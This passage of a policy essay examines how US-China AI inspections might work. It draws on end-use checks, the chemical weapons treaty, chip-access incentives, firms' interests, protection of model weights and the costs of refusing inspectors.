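In American end-use checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requests the visit, judges the result and decides whether to punish the buyer, so routine visits are not separate from accusations. This gives the checks their force, but it also gives the Chinese government a reason to resist them whenever it is angry about other American restrictions. China would find it easier to admit a neutral agency that only reported what it found.

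An AI inspection agency could follow the OPCW, which first raises a doubt privately with the government concerned. But the OPCW can take weeks to do this, and an AI agency might have only hours. Faster reporting would help governments respond but would also turn more technical faults into diplomatic incidents.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing automatically trigger inspections, so that no government has to accuse another. They want to keep these inspections from going unused, as the OPCW's challenge inspections have. Automatic triggers could spare governments some political risk, but only if false alarms were rare. If faulty equipment triggered inspections at American data centers several times a month, Congress would probably blame the agency, and perhaps China too.

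The incident channel could help by letting officials explain an alarm before anyone announced it, or ask about something inspectors had not seen. For now, it lets one country warn the other about a serious incident, but it does not let either check that the warning is complete.

### Chips as a reward

Many supporters of AI inspections think access to advanced chips is the best incentive for countries to join a treaty. Just as the chemical treaty restricts trade with non-members, an AI treaty could let countries buy these chips only if they accepted inspections. The end-use checks show that this kind of pressure can work on China, at least for a while.

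The United States has tried offering easier trade in return for openness. Its Validated End-User program let approved factories in China receive American equipment without a separate license for each shipment, and the factories had to agree to visits by American officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed three facilities in China from the program at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). BIS said it was closing a loophole, but from a factory owner's point of view, a foreign government had withdrawn the reward for openness.

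The chemical treaty's trade rules bind every member and no single government can rewrite them, so they are harder to change than American chip controls. Those controls have also become part of the trade negotiations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes former officials' concern that the government was trading national security decisions for commercial concessions. If Washington can relax or tighten chip sales to get a better deal on other goods, China has little reason to expect steady access to chips in return for accepting inspections.

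The reward is also losing value, because China has less to lose by turning inspectors away as it depends less on American chips. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China only older chips and acknowledged that China would otherwise make its own, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). China had already discouraged its firms from buying the H20.

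The United States needs critical materials from China, so a treaty could guarantee its members supplies of both those materials and chips, giving both countries something to lose. But Washington restricts chips to keep them from China's army, and guaranteed supplies would undo that policy unless inspectors could show that the chips stayed in civilian data centers. Each side would also want to receive the benefits before it took the risk.

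### What the firms want

AI companies might come to support a treaty, as chemical companies did. Six have accepted the idea of outside auditors, but an auditor they hire at home is much less threatening than an inspector from an international agency.

The interests of chip makers, AI developers and cloud companies differ more than those of the chemical companies did. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, and inspections that reassured Washington could help it do so. An American developer that competes with Chinese models might prefer that China had fewer chips. Cloud companies would have to collect more information about their customers, as a new American rule already requires some of them to do.

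Chinese companies have cooperated when their supplies depended on it. The firms that asked for end-use checks in 2022 wanted to stay off the Entity List, and their requests may have made it easier for the ministry to change its position. But the firms could not admit an officer until the ministry agreed to a visit.

Chinese customers might suspect Nvidia of spying for Washington if it offered to put location checks in its chips, and American lawmakers might accuse it of helping smugglers if it refused. A chip maker that supplies both countries would therefore find it safer to follow a standard that both governments had approved.

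### Secrets worth more than a recipe

A thief could use an AI developer's model weights much more easily than a solvent maker's catalyst recipe. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips could run the model the same day.

The United States and China already suspect each other of stealing technology, and each would have strong reasons to recruit inspectors as spies. They could handle the problem as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, by letting each government reject particular inspectors in advance. Each would probably reject all of the other's inspectors, leaving only those from other countries, some of which have companies that compete in AI.

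The audit agreement offers some reassurance. China let American inspectors read complete working papers, although it had argued for years that they might contain state secrets. But most of those papers described the accounts of listed companies, which publish much of that information anyway, whereas a developer's weights have no comparable public version.

If AI methods go out of date in one or two years, an inspector who joins a competitor three years later has fewer useful secrets to share, which would protect the companies a little. The agency could require a waiting period before former inspectors worked for AI developers, though it would have to pay them in the meantime.

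The stronger protection would be to keep people away from the secrets altogether, for example by using the sealed computer systems that researchers have proposed. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment, and the quarrel over the H20 chip suggests that the two trust each other little. Companies are right to treat this protection as unproven until engineers from both countries have built and attacked such a system together.

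### What a refusal would cost

In other inspection systems, governments have usually kept admitting inspectors when refusing would have hurt them much more. In October 2022, the United States made refusal more harmful to China by threatening to put Chinese firms on the Entity List, and China soon started scheduling visits. No country can put similar pressure on American data centers. China could withhold critical materials, but American officials might call that blackmail and look for other suppliers.

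Both governments would also have much to lose by letting inspectors in. Global Times reported that Trump, after returning from Shenzhen, said "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI. A government that believes this will see any leak or delay as a step toward losing. Most armies had decided they could do without chemical weapons, but neither the United States nor China has decided that about advanced AI.

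Optimists about an agreement can answer that both governments also fear the technology. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, and the incident channel suggests that each side expects accidents. If one of them came to fear its own AI systems more than the other country's, inspections would become more attractive, because it could slow down without trusting its rival. But Trump has called AI "almost completely good", so his government does not seem close to that point.

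A smaller experiment would be possible without a treaty. The United States allows Nvidia to sell some advanced chips, such as the H200, to China under license. It could let an international team, instead of American officers, check that those chips stayed where the buyers said they were. Avellar argues that export checks of this kind could also test methods for later AI agreements. China might admit the team more readily, and its firms would have an immediate reason to cooperate. But the team would see only Chinese data centers, and only for as long as China wanted American chips.
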